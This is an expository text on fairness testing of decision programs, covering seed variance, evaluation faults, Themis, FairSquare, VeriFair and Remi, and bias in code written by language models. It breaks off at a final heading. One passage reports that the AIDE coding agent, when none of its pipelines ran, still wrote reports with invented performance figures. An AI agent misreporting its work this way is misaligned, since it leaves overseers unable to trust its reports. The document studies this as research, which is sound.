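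To test a single choice, the inspector holds everything else fixed, trains each version with several seeds and compares the effect with the variation between seeds. Suppose the bank uses a random forest and wants to know whether limiting `max_features` widens the gap in false negative rates. It uses the same training records and test applicants throughout, and gets these gaps in percentage points:

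| Seed | Square-root limit | No limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Mean | 8.6 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

If the bank had run only seed 2, it would have concluded that the limit makes the model slightly fairer. With five seeds, the standard error of the mean difference is 2.14 / √5 = 0.96. The 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from −0.1 to 5.3, so the bank cannot quite rule out that the limit has no effect. If 20 seeds gave the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would be 1.6 to 3.6, which would be clear evidence of an effect.

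When each version has been run only once, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) suggests ignoring a difference smaller than 2.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because both runs vary. In the bank example, σ is about 1.25 points, so a difference of less than about 3.5 points between two single runs would be ignored.

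Their own experiment, in speech recognition, compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, the token rate (the number of audio tokens the system uses per second of speech). Across three seeds and three token rates, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and the token rate for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, the token rate accounted for 87.5% and 90.8% of the variation. A bank that has tested a design choice for one protected attribute therefore cannot assume the same result for another.

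Both versions should approve the same number of people, because a change in the overall approval rate may otherwise look like a change in fairness, as it did with the compressed language model. Varying the seed shows only what would happen if the bank retrained on the same records. To find out whether the result holds for other applicants, the bank also has to vary how it splits the data, as d'Alosio and Moussa did in each of their 20 repetitions.

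### Faults in the evaluation code

A single average can hide how well a model performs for one group, as Moodle's F1 score does. Averaging a fairness measure can also hide large differences between training runs. In one image-labelling task, Qian and colleagues found that the overall disparate impact varied by at most 2.6 percentage points between identical runs, but the figure for a single label ranged from 0 to 100%.

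Programs also differ in how they calculate average odds difference, which combines the gaps in true and false positive rates. Suppose the bank approves applicants who would repay 10 percentage points less often in group B than in group A, and applicants who would default 10 points more often. The formula in Ganesh and colleagues averages the absolute values of these gaps, giving 10 points. The formula in d'Alosio and Moussa averages the signed gaps, which cancel to zero. An inspector who sees only the measure's name in a report would not notice the difference.

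Leakage occurs when information from the test set, or about the outcome, reaches the model during training. If a table has several rows per person, a random split can put the same person in both the training and test sets. Suppose customers in group A usually have three past loans and those in group B only one. The model will have seen many of group A's test customers during training, so its measured error rate for that group will be lower than it would be for new applicants. Zhang and Chu split their hospital data by patient to avoid this. They also excluded fields in their mortgage data that depend on the decision, such as the interest rate and the reason for denial.

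An implausibly good result can be a sign of leakage. Predictions of reoffending on the COMPAS data are usually right about two-thirds of the time, but Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues report accuracies of around 97%. That doesn't prove leakage, but an inspector should check for a column that reveals the outcome being predicted.

Leakage can also occur when a program uses the test set to choose between models. The FairRF paper says in one passage that the validation set guides the search, and in another that the testing set does. This may be a writing error, and checking which table the code passes to the scoring function would show which set the search uses.

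Some groups are too small for their error rates to be measured precisely. If the test set contains 50 good applicants from a group and the model rejects 10% of them, the 95% interval for the false negative rate is roughly 2% to 18%. With 1,500 good applicants, it is 8.5% to 11.5%. One accent group in the speech study had only 51 recordings, so Ginjala and colleagues built a larger test set with 1,500 per group. This made the interval for the gap between accents nine times narrower but hardly changed the variation between seeds. Evaluation code may also skip groups below a minimum size, and the inspector should check whether the report discloses this.

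The last fault is choosing the measure after seeing the results. Of the 22 techniques that Qian and colleagues tested, 15 worsened at least one of seven bias measures, and a developer could leave out any measure that got worse. Ginjala and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their main measure in advance, and a rule for when to drop it. The change history of the bank's code may show whether a measure was added to the evaluation script before or after the first results.

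The inspector should also look for loops that train many models and report the best. In the bank example, the fairest of ten runs with the square-root limit would have a gap of about 6.5 points on average, compared with a true mean of 8.6. The bank may choose its model this way if it uses the validation set to choose and then measures the gap again on the test set, but it should not present the result as evidence that its training method is fair.

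### Whether bias lies in the data alone

Some researchers look for the source of bias mainly in the data. In *Fairway*, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) start from the view in earlier work that a model acquires bias from its training data, and they search for the records responsible. Their method also adjusts the model during training, and they accept that bias can enter at any step of software development.

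The experiments on training choices rule out the strong version of the claim. Logistic regression trained on the same Adult data produced gaps of 0.1 and 23 points at nearly the same accuracy. Identical data also gave gaps of 27.3% and 39.9% in runs that differed only in how the hardware rounded its sums.

Training choices often matter because of some weakness in the data, such as a group with few records. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the variation between training runs to such a weakness, and better data might reduce the effect of every later choice. In the speech study, training on more than twice as much data, and more varied data, reduced the seed's influence on most measures but did not remove it.

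The health algorithm doesn't fit either version neatly. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the target as part of the data, but a person chose it, and the hospital's records contained other possible targets. Black and colleagues found that several student teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more. If the target had remained cost, more records would only have helped the algorithm predict cost more accurately.

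## Testing and verifying the decision program for discrimination

Once the bank has a finished decision program, an inspector can test it by running it on an applicant, changing the protected attribute, running it again and comparing the two decisions. If they differ, the pair shows individual discrimination. The inspector does not need to know which decision was right, because the difference is the failure. Testers call this a metamorphic test.

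Suppose a woman applies to a bank with the title "Ms", an income of $40,000 and six years in her job. To test for sex discrimination, the inspector changes her sex to male and her title to "Mr", and leaves her income and years in the job unchanged. If the score rises from 0.73 to 0.76, it crosses the bank's threshold of 0.75, so the decision changes and the pair fails the test. If it rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the bank refuses both versions and the pair passes, even though the model scores the male version higher. Recording the scores as well as the decisions would reveal this difference.

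### Random testing with Themis

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, automated this experiment in a tool called Themis. The user supplies the program, a schema that lists the valid values of each input, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis doesn't need the source code. It works as follows:

1. It draws an applicant at random, with every valid value equally likely.
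2. It runs the program on that applicant and on the variants that differ only in the protected attributes.
3. It counts the applicant as a failure as soon as one variant gets a different decision.
4. It repeats this until the margin of error is small enough.

The share of applicants who fail, p, is the causal discrimination score. After r applicants, the margin of error is

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

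where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a score of about 10% to within one percentage point, Themis needs about 3,500 applicants.

The score can reveal discrimination that a comparison of groups would miss. In one example, a bank approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of the other group with the most savings. Both groups have the same selection rate. But if the random choice ignores savings, changing applicants' race would change the decision for about 42% of them.

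Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight financial decision systems. Twelve came from research on avoiding discrimination, but some of these still discriminated, in the worst case on 98% of one subset of the possible inputs.

Testing every combination of attributes would take too long, so Themis skips any whose result it can infer. If the score for sex is above the user's limit, the score for sex and age together must be too, because everyone whose decision changes with sex alone also counts toward the combined score. Such shortcuts cut the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on average.

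However, the stopping rule can end testing too early. If no applicant has failed so far, p is 0 and the formula gives a margin of zero, so Themis stops as soon as it reaches its minimum sample. If the program discriminates against one applicant in 2,000 and the minimum is 1,000, Themis will report a score of exactly zero about 60% of the time. After r tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/r, which is 0.3% here, and the inspector should report that figure instead of zero.

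### Searching with gradients and neurons

If failures are rare, an inspector with white-box access to a neural network can search near the decision boundary, where failures are most likely because a small effect of the protected attribute is enough to change the outcome. To move toward the boundary, the inspector can use the gradient of the network's score with respect to its inputs, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on the score.

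Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, use gradients in a two-phase search called ADF. The first phase looks for failing pairs across the whole range of inputs, and the second looks for more of them close to those already found. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey with the same title as the Themis paper, describes the same two phases in several later tools. *MAFT* (2024) sets out the first phase step by step:

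1. Sort the original records into clusters and choose starting points from them, so that the search covers different kinds of people.
2. For each starting point, run every version that differs only in the protected attributes, and save the person if any decision differs.
3. Otherwise, change the person's other inputs slightly and try again, up to a fixed number of times.

At the bank, a starting applicant might score 0.60 as a woman and 0.63 as a man, so the bank refuses both versions. If the gradient shows that income raises the score fastest, the search increases the applicant's income until the scores are 0.74 and 0.77. That pair fails, and the second phase tries small changes to the applicant's income, debt and other details.

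Gradients can vanish when a network's prediction has very high confidence, because small input changes then barely affect the score. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a later tool, NeuronFair, avoids this problem by targeting biased neurons, which respond to the protected attribute. MAFT estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so it needs no white-box access.

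Another tool, DICE, measures how much a decision depends on protected attributes, not only whether it does. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how DICE varies a person's protected attributes, groups the resulting outcomes into clusters and searches for people whose outcomes form as many clusters as possible. A person whose score takes five clearly different values as age and ethnicity vary is a worse case than one whose score takes two.

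The number of failing pairs such a search finds depends on how long it runs and how well it works. This number doesn't show how common discrimination is among applicants, because the search targets areas where failures are concentrated. An inspector needs a random sample to estimate how common it is.

### Test applicants who could not exist

A search that can change any input may produce a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. *Latent Imitator* (2023) notes that earlier methods cannot guarantee legitimate or natural test cases. The survey passage in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* reports that white-box tools often fail to produce natural ones. A pair of such unrealistic inputs still shows how the program behaves, but it does not represent real applicants whom the program could harm.

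*Latent Imitator* presents LIMI, a tool that uses a generator, which is a neural network trained to produce realistic records. LIMI searches near the decision boundary within the generator's compact representation of people. The resulting records look more like real applicants, but the generator has the same gaps as its training data. If earlier steps in the pipeline left only 63 members of group B, the generator has few examples of that group to learn from.

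Galhotra and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of testing only realistic inputs, which can hide discrimination that broader tests would reveal. The two views are compatible if the inspector keeps the results of the two kinds of test separate. A test on invented applicants can show whether the program ever uses the protected attribute. To find out how many people this affects, the inspector can pair each real applicant with an invented counterpart.

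The counterpart can still be unrealistic. Changing sex may require changing "husband" to "wife", which is easy. When a 55-year-old's age is changed to 25, it isn't obvious what to do about 30 years of work history. Comparing people a few years apart avoids most of this difficulty but misses effects that build up over decades.

### Proving a ratio with FairSquare

Tests can find discrimination but can't prove its absence. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, present FairSquare, a tool that can prove or disprove a fairness requirement. It takes a decision program and a population model, which is a second program that generates random applicants. The requirement is usually a ratio of probabilities:

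P(hire | minority) / P(hire | majority) > 1 − ε

where ε is the shortfall that the user will tolerate. Their example is a hiring program, shown here in condensed form:

```python
def applicant():
    ethnicity = normal(0, 10)
    rank = normal(25, 10)    # college rank
    years = normal(10, 5)    # experience
    if ethnicity > 10:       # minority
        rank += 5
    return rank, years

def hire(rank, years):
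    return rank <= 5 or years - rank > -5
```

The first number in each pair of brackets is a mean and the second a standard deviation. A smaller number means a better college rank. The function `hire` never reads ethnicity, so it satisfies non-interference, but minority applicants come from colleges that rank five places worse on average.

The hiring rates can be worked out by hand. For the majority, `years - rank` has a mean of 10 − 25 = −15 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11.2. The threshold of −5 is 10/11.2 ≈ 0.89 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of exceeding it is 0.186. For the minority, the mean is −20, so the threshold is 15/11.2 ≈ 1.34 standard deviations above the mean and the probability is 0.090. The rule for top-five colleges barely changes the rates, because nearly everyone it covers also meets the other condition. The rates are therefore about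 0.19 and 0.09, with a minority-to-majority ratio of 0.48.

Most programs are too complicated for this shortcut. FairSquare instead translates both programs into a formula describing every combination of ethnicity, rank and experience that leads to a hire. These combinations form a region in three dimensions. A solver (software that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions) searches for a box entirely inside the region.

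The probability of a box is easy to calculate because it is the product of one probability for each side. FairSquare adds it to a running total, excludes that box and looks for another. The total is a lower bound on the true probability. Doing the same for the combinations that do not lead to a hire gives an upper bound. The tool stops when the bounds are tight enough to determine whether the ratio meets the requirement.

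*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggests using the boxes as a certificate. An outsider could check that each box lies in the right region and add up the probabilities, without repeating the search.

With ε set to 0.1, FairSquare proves that the hiring program is unfair. Albarghouthi and colleagues then repair it by multiplying experience by five, so that college rank matters less, and FairSquare proves that the new ratio is above 0.9. The same arithmetic as before gives new hiring rates of about 82% and 87%, a ratio of 0.95.

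But the repaired program hires about five times as many people. If the employer raised the cut-off until the program again hired 19% of the majority, the ratio would be only about 0.72. The proof is correct, but much of the improvement comes from hiring nearly everyone. The compressed language model passed its fairness test in the same way, by selecting more people.

### The 39 benchmark problems

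Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 small models on the Adult income data: four decision trees, four linear classifiers and three neural networks. They treated a prediction of high income as the offer of a high salary, and required the ratio for women to be above 0.85. They also adjusted two of the models in favour of women. They tested each of the 13 programs with three population models, allowing up to 900 seconds for the search:

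| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables independent | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network, in which some variables depend on others | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Same network with an added constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 11 | 7 |

None of the decision trees uses sex as an input. Three of the four original trees were nevertheless unfair under both Bayesian networks, because other variables in those models carry information about sex. Under the first population model, all variables are independent of one another, so any program that does not use sex as an input is necessarily fair.

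One of the adjusted programs was a decision tree that reversed 15% of its low-salary decisions for women. It met the requirement under all three population models, but its accuracy fell from 79% to 76%. Unlike the original tree, it had to consider a person's sex, so it satisfied one definition of fairness but violated another, which is that decisions should not depend on sex.

### Verifying larger models

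The main limitation of FairSquare is size. The largest neural network in its benchmark had 37 parameters. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, replace the search for boxes with random samples. Their tool, VeriFair, draws applicants from the population model, runs the decision program on them and estimates each group's selection rate. It continues until it can guarantee that

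P(answer is correct) ≥ 1 − Δ

where the user chooses Δ. An ordinary confidence interval would not justify this guarantee, because a tool that checks after every few samples has many chances to stop at a misleading moment. VeriFair uses a wider interval that remains valid however often it checks.

Bastani and colleagues set Δ, the maximum allowed probability of a wrong answer, to 10⁻¹⁰. VeriFair was faster than FairSquare on each of the 12 largest benchmark problems. It verified a network with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, although that network classified sketches rather than making decisions about people. The tool needs only black-box access to the decision program, so a bank could let an outsider test its program without revealing the code.

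VeriFair may never finish if the ratio is exactly at the limit, because no finite sample can then establish whether the ratio meets it. It finishes slowly when the ratio is close to the limit, and halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

Both tools verify group fairness, whereas *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) verifies individual fairness in neural networks. It uses a solver to search for two people who differ in a protected attribute and get different decisions. If the solver finds such a pair, the developer has a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the network is fair for every possible input. This search is very slow for large networks, so Fairify first uses white-box access to simplify the network. Biswas and Rajan evaluated it on 25 real-world networks.

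A proof of this kind establishes fairness for every possible input, which *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) calls global individual fairness. Local fairness usually covers only inputs close to particular ones, such as people similar to one applicant. The paper notes that verification alone does not make a model fairer, and its method builds the guarantee into training instead.

| Tool | Question | Access needed | Answer |
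|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | What share of possible applicants would get a different decision if the attribute changed? | Ability to run the program, and a schema | An estimate with a margin of error |
| FairSquare | Is the ratio between groups above the limit? | The program's code and a population model | A proof either way, or a timeout |
| VeriFair | Is the ratio between groups above the limit? | Ability to run the program, and a population model | An answer with a chosen probability of error |
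| Fairify | Does any pair of similar people get different decisions? | The network's internals | A proof or a counterexample, if the solver finishes |

A bank can pass Fairify's test by leaving sex out of its model's inputs, even if the model relies heavily on proxies for it. FairSquare and VeriFair can detect a proxy's effect, but only if the population model links the proxy to the protected attribute.

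### How the population model affects the verdict

In the hiring program, that connection is a single line, `rank += 5`. Changing the number changes the verdict, although the decision program stays the same:

| Places added to the minority's college rank | Hiring rate, majority | Hiring rate, minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 18.6% | 14.2% | 0.76 |
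| 5 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.48 |

If the rule is a ratio of at least 0.80, the program passes with a difference of one place and fails with two. A company that writes its own population model could therefore get the result it wants. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that a government agency could publish a model, based for example on census data, that employers would have to use.

This would prevent the most obvious manipulation, but loan and job applicants are not a random sample of the population. An inspector should compare any published model with records of actual applicants, taken before the pipeline filters them. Otherwise, the population model will leave out the same people as the training data.

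### Turning failing pairs into rules

A developer with thousands of failing pairs still has to find out what they have in common. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for this called Remi. It labels each pair by whether the two decisions agree, then trains a decision tree to predict the label from the applicants' features. Each path that leads mostly to failing pairs becomes a rule.

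Akash and colleagues tried Remi on the FairSquare hiring program. They generated 30,000 applicants, switched each one's ethnicity and adjusted the college rank to match. The decision changed in 2,250 cases, or 7.5%. (The hiring rates calculated above imply about 9.6%, so their method of making pairs may differ slightly from the printed program.)

Without the adjustment, no decision would have changed, because `hire` doesn't read ethnicity. The result therefore depends on the claim that a different ethnicity would have led the same person to a different college. The inspector has to defend this claim about society separately. The adjustment also goes beyond changing only what must change, such as "Ms" to "Mr".

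One of the rules covers people with a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25 and between about 12 and 14.8 years of experience, whose counterparts have a rank between 17.85 and 22.95. An applicant with a rank of 16 and 13 years of experience scores 13 − 16 = −3, which is enough to get the job. With a rank of 21, the same person scores −8 and is rejected.

Remi needed 97 rules to cover 98% of the failures because the tree divides people into rectangular groups, while the program's boundary is a diagonal line. The rules also describe applicants rather than lines of code. Reading the source is quicker for a program this short, but rules are more useful for a neural network, which has no readable source for its decisions.

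The researchers tested Remi on six small programs with known faults and report that it located the faults in over 83% of cases, or five of the six. The test was small, and they limited the main rival tool to one round of a search that normally takes several.

The rules covered only about half of the failures on the sixth program. That program makes some decisions partly at random, so the two versions of a person can get different results by chance. An inspector should give both runs the same random numbers before calling such a difference discrimination.

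Remi can also use the rules as a guardrail, which withholds the automatic decision from anyone who matches a rule and refers the case to a person. In the hiring program, the guardrail cut failures from 2,250 to 2, but it also withheld decisions from 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated consistently. In total, about 16% of applicants would have to wait for a human decision, and the experiment does not show whether that decision would be fairer.

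The team then tested 20 neural networks trained on the Adult data or on a bank's marketing data. They report that guardrails reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%, but their detailed results range from 42% to 95%, depending on which search tool supplied the failing pairs. For one network, discriminatory decisions fell from 7,667 to 3,972 with pairs from Themis, and from 74,169 to 3,927 with pairs from LIMI. Almost the same number remained in both cases, so LIMI's higher percentage mostly reflects its larger starting number. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs may be invalid, because nobody fully knows how the features in these datasets depend on one another.

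The usual alternative to a guardrail is to retrain the model on the failing cases. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced discrimination by 57% to 60% on average. *Fairness Invariants* reports less encouraging results. Retraining with pairs from Themis increased the number of failures in 15 of the 20 networks. Retraining with pairs from LIMI reduced failures in all 12 networks where the team tried it, but three of those networks had an F1 score of 0.00 afterward because they had practically stopped identifying high earners. A developer who looked only at the number of failures would have mistaken these three for fairer models.

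### What FairLint-DL measures

*FairLint-DL*, the code-editor extension that flags protected columns by name, brings several of these methods together. A developer right-clicks on a data file, and the extension trains a small neural network on it, varies the protected attributes and searches for failing cases with gradients. The first run takes about a minute and a half, and later ones about 12 seconds. The paper reports results for three public datasets:

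| Measure | Adult | German Credit | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Mean discrimination score (QID, in bits) | 0.619 | 0.935 | 0.284 |
| People with a score above 0.1 | 96.0% | 100.0% | 51.6% |
| Mean impact ratio | 0.581 | 0.939 | 0.815 |
| People who violate the four-fifths rule | 69.8% | 3.5% | 42.2% |
| Gap in selection rates between groups | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.000 |
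| Accuracy of the network | 84.1% | 68.5% | 88.3% |

On German Credit, the tool classified every person tested as a case of individual discrimination, while the impact ratio of 0.94 easily satisfied the four-fifths rule. Individual and group fairness can conflict, but these figures don't show it, though the paper presents them as an example.

QID stands for quantitative individual discrimination. The tool predicts a person's outcome for each combination of protected attributes, averages the predictions and calculates

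QID = −[p̄ log₂ p̄ + (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)]

where p̄ is the average probability of the favourable outcome. As written, this formula measures how unsure the model is. Suppose a model ignores sex and gives an applicant a 60% chance of good credit either way. The average is 60% and QID is 0.97 bits, far above the threshold of 0.1. Any average between about 1.3% and 98.7% exceeds the threshold.

The network for German Credit was right only 68.5% of the time, so it was probably unsure about almost everyone. That alone could explain the 100%. To correct the score, a developer could calculate the same quantity for each separate prediction and subtract the average from QID. The result is zero for a model that ignores the protected attributes.

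For each person tested, the tool varies the protected attributes and divides the lowest predicted probability by the highest. The ratio of 0.94 for German Credit is the average of these individual ratios, not an impact ratio between groups. On average, the lowest probability was about 6% below the highest, and only 3.5% of people had a ratio of 0.8 or less. This suggests that age and sex had little effect on most predictions. The zero for Bank Marketing is misleading because the network predicted the majority outcome for nearly everyone.

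Even with better formulas, the results would describe the network that FairLint-DL trains, not the developer's own model. The tool doesn't analyse source code, so it cannot detect a join that drops customers, a badly chosen threshold or a faulty evaluation script. It also cannot confirm that the developer has fixed such a problem. It does identify the layers and neurons most sensitive to protected attributes, but these belong to the stand-in network. They don't show a bank how to repair a random forest, which has no neurons.

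The stand-in can still give an early warning that a dataset allows a model to learn a difference between groups. The researchers have not compared their network with alternatives such as boosted decision trees, so it is unknown how far the warning applies to other models. The bank would have to run the paired test on its own program, with the threshold and settings it uses.

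## Checking code written by language models and using models as reviewers

Suppose a programmer at the bank stops writing the loan program by hand and instead describes the task to a language model, which returns working code within a minute. Models now write much of the code that companies use, and people may read it only briefly. An inspector then has no author to ask why the features include a particular column.

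The code can also change when the same request is repeated. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, made 334 requests for functions that judge people's income, employability or health insurance. With GPT-4-turbo, 52% of the functions treated people differently by age. When the researchers repeated each request five times, 84% of the requests produced such a function at least once, but only 18% did so every time. The inspector therefore has to check the program that will run, not just approve the model or prompt in advance.

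### The Code Bias Score

Most studies of generated code report a Code Bias Score:

CBS = N_b / N

The bias score is N_b/N, where N is the number of programs a model has written and N_b is the number that count as biased. Researchers calculate it for one attribute, such as age, or for all protected attributes together. The score depends heavily on how they decide which programs to count.

One way to check code for bias is to look for protected attributes in it. Bui and colleagues count a program as biased with respect to race if race influences its prediction. They gave each program to a language model, Gemma 3 27B, and asked it to list the features that influence the prediction. Its answers were 98% accurate on 126 programs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. But listing features is a well-defined task and much easier than judging whether their use is fair.

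The other way is to run paired tests, which change only the protected attribute and compare the results. Huang and colleagues use a syntax tree to find the values that matter in each program, such as an age limit of 30, and add values from other generated programs. With three ages and two sexes, there are six tests for age (three pairs of ages for each sex) and three for sex (one pair at each age). A program counts as biased if any test finds a difference. On code from one of Google's models, the tests raised no false alarms and missed 12 of 153 biased cases.

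Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Unveiled*, present a tool called Solar, which generates paired tests from a description of the task. They also provide SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 tasks such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, a licence or a job. For one task, GPT-3.5 wrote this function:

```python
def suitable_for_journalist(self):
    if self.gender != 'transgender' and self.major == 'journalism':
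        return True
    return False
```

Solar's test for gender fails on this function, because a transgender person gets a different answer from the others.

Some researchers require more than one difference. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, used a threshold of 10% of the people in a dataset. With this threshold, GPT-4o scored zero for race on the Adult income data, although another measure in the paper implies that changing race altered a few decisions. Such a threshold may be acceptable for comparing models, but an inspector approving a single program should look at every failing pair.

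*FairCoder* (2025) argues that paired tests can overlook differences between groups and fail when a model refuses to write the code. Solar's score also leaves out programs that do not run. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies treat refusals and non-running programs the same way.

### Pipelines compared with if-statements

In early studies, researchers mostly asked models for simple rules written as if-statements, such as a function that approves a loan if certain conditions hold. Bui and colleagues compared rules of this kind with machine-learning pipelines, which are closer to what a bank would use. They gave ten models 350 requests based on seven datasets, including some on credit, reoffending and insurance costs. In each request, they listed the available attributes and told the model to use only useful ones.

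On average, a sensitive attribute appeared in 88.3% of the pipelines and 58.7% of the if-statement programs, according to the body of the paper (the abstract gives 87.7% and 59.2%). A test that uses only if-statements can miss the problem entirely. For example, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B showed no significant use of race when it wrote if-statements to predict income, but it included race in 94% of its pipelines for the same task.

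The number of available attributes may explain part of the gap. On data about crime rates, Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive attributes in 90% of its if-statement programs when it had five other attributes to choose from, but in only 20% when it had 90 others. For pipelines, the figures were 95% and 93%. Each attribute in an if-statement needs its own rule, whereas adding a column to a feature list takes one word.

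The models selected attributes rather than copying the whole list. Bui and colleagues had added three irrelevant attributes to each dataset: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. Llama 3.3 70B included 89.1% of the sensitive attributes in its pipelines but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers call this a deliberate choice. A simpler reading is that the model followed the instruction to use what is useful and applied no further rule about protected attributes, since race and age often help to predict outcomes recorded in an unequal society.

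### When an included attribute does harm

Bui and colleagues acknowledge that including an attribute creates a risk of discrimination but does not prove that any occurs. They did not run the programs, and a trained model might give the attribute no weight. This concern applies less to if-statements, because a rule that adds points for men has an effect as soon as it runs.

Leaving out a sensitive attribute does not always make a system fairer. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) describes an automatic search for pipelines that were both accurate and fair. The search kept sensitive attributes when they improved fairness. People can also disagree about which attributes are sensitive. For insurance costs, Bui and colleagues include age and region, although US law allows health insurers to vary premiums by both.

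The generated pipelines are still flawed despite these objections. The researchers read 180 of them by hand, including 90 that the models wrote after being explicitly told not to use sensitive attributes. All 180 used these attributes as ordinary inputs, and none applied a technique to correct bias. The 88% is best understood as the share of cases in which an inspector would find a use of a sensitive attribute that nobody had justified.

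### Coding agents and fairness instructions

Code meant to improve fairness can also mislead an inspector. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, two agents that write, run and improve whole pipelines, on detecting skin cancer in photographs. They wrote four instructions, ranging from a doctor's plain request to one that suggested specific fairness methods, and ran each agent seven times with each instruction.

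About half of MLZero's pipelines used skin tone as an input when given the plain request. With the most detailed instruction, all seven AIDE pipelines monitored fairness and included steps to improve it, often by giving more weight to images of rarer skin tones. Two of MLZero's seven pipelines also reweighted by skin tone.

Neither agent's results became fairer. For the patients with the darkest skin, the models often did little better than chance at telling cancers from harmless marks, and reweighting did not help. A reviewer who only read the code would have found the fairness step and might have approved it.

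In some AIDE runs, no pipeline ran successfully, but the agent still wrote a report with invented performance figures. An inspector therefore has to rerun the evaluation instead of relying on the agent's summary. The agents used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Naming the attributes in the request

Instructions work better when they are specific. Bui and colleagues tried several on Llama 3.3 70B:

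| Instruction | Sensitive attributes in pipelines |
|---|---|
| None about fairness | 89.1% |
| Avoid biased code | 85.7% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 57.1% |
| Do not use race, sex, age, foreign origin, city or region | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues found that naming the protected attribute reduced GPT-4o's score to zero on all three of their datasets. A score of zero does not rule out proxies such as postcodes. Naming the attributes worked much less well for the small model CodeGemma 7B, whose score fell only from 98.8% to 76.2%.

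Letting the model choose the attributes is less reliable. Chen and colleagues first asked GPT-4o what information it would need, then showed it the available columns and let it decide which to use. The score for sex on credit data fell from 21% to 1%, but the score for race on the COMPAS data rose from 7% to 80%.

Vague instructions to be fair can increase bias. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and consider the conditions carefully "to ensure fairness", and the share of biased programs rose from 60.6% to 72.7%.

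### A reviewer that reads code without running it

Rabbi and colleagues then tested a system in which separate copies of a model write, review and repair the code. It works as follows:

1. An analyst turns the task description into a list of requirements.
2. A second analyst sorts the attributes into required and restricted. Any attribute that the task does not clearly need is restricted.
3. A developer writes the program from these requirements.
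4. A reviewer checks that the program works as intended, and a repairer fixes any faults.
5. A fairness reviewer reads the code without running it and reports each use of a restricted attribute and each required attribute that is missing.
6. A fairness repairer rewrites the program, which then goes back to step 4, for up to three rounds.

The researchers measured the results on the 343 tasks with Solar's paired tests, which the system itself never saw:

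| Share of programs biased by | First version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any attribute | 48.4% | 28.0% | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| Age | 28.0% | 14.0% | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| Education | 18.1% | 9.9% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Gender | 4.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Employment status | 22.2% | 18.1% | 16.9% | 16.6% |

The programs also got better at using the attributes they needed, so the repairer was not simply deleting conditions. The size of the reduction in bias is less certain. The paper reports 65%, but in another of its experiments, GPT-3.5 working as a lone developer produced biased code for 36.0% of the tasks. Compared with that figure, the system cut bias by about half. The researchers also ran the system only once per task.

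Bias by employment status barely decreased. The percentages imply that 58 programs were still biased after the third round, and that 57 of them treated people differently by employment status. Rabbi and colleagues explain that the reviewer tended to accept employment status when it appeared next to income, because the two are related in the real world. GPT-3.5 played every role, so the same association led it to add the condition as developer and accept it as reviewer.

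Some of these uses may have been legitimate. The benchmark lists employee status among the relevant attributes for social-benefit tasks, and a scheme for unemployed people has to check whether applicants have a job. The paper gives scores by attribute, not by type of task, so its figures do not show how many of the 57 programs were written for such tasks.

A different model might make a better reviewer, but it could easily miss the same bias. Rabbi and colleagues tested code from four models by different companies, and at least 10% of each model's programs used employment status unfairly.

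### Newer models as writers and reviewers

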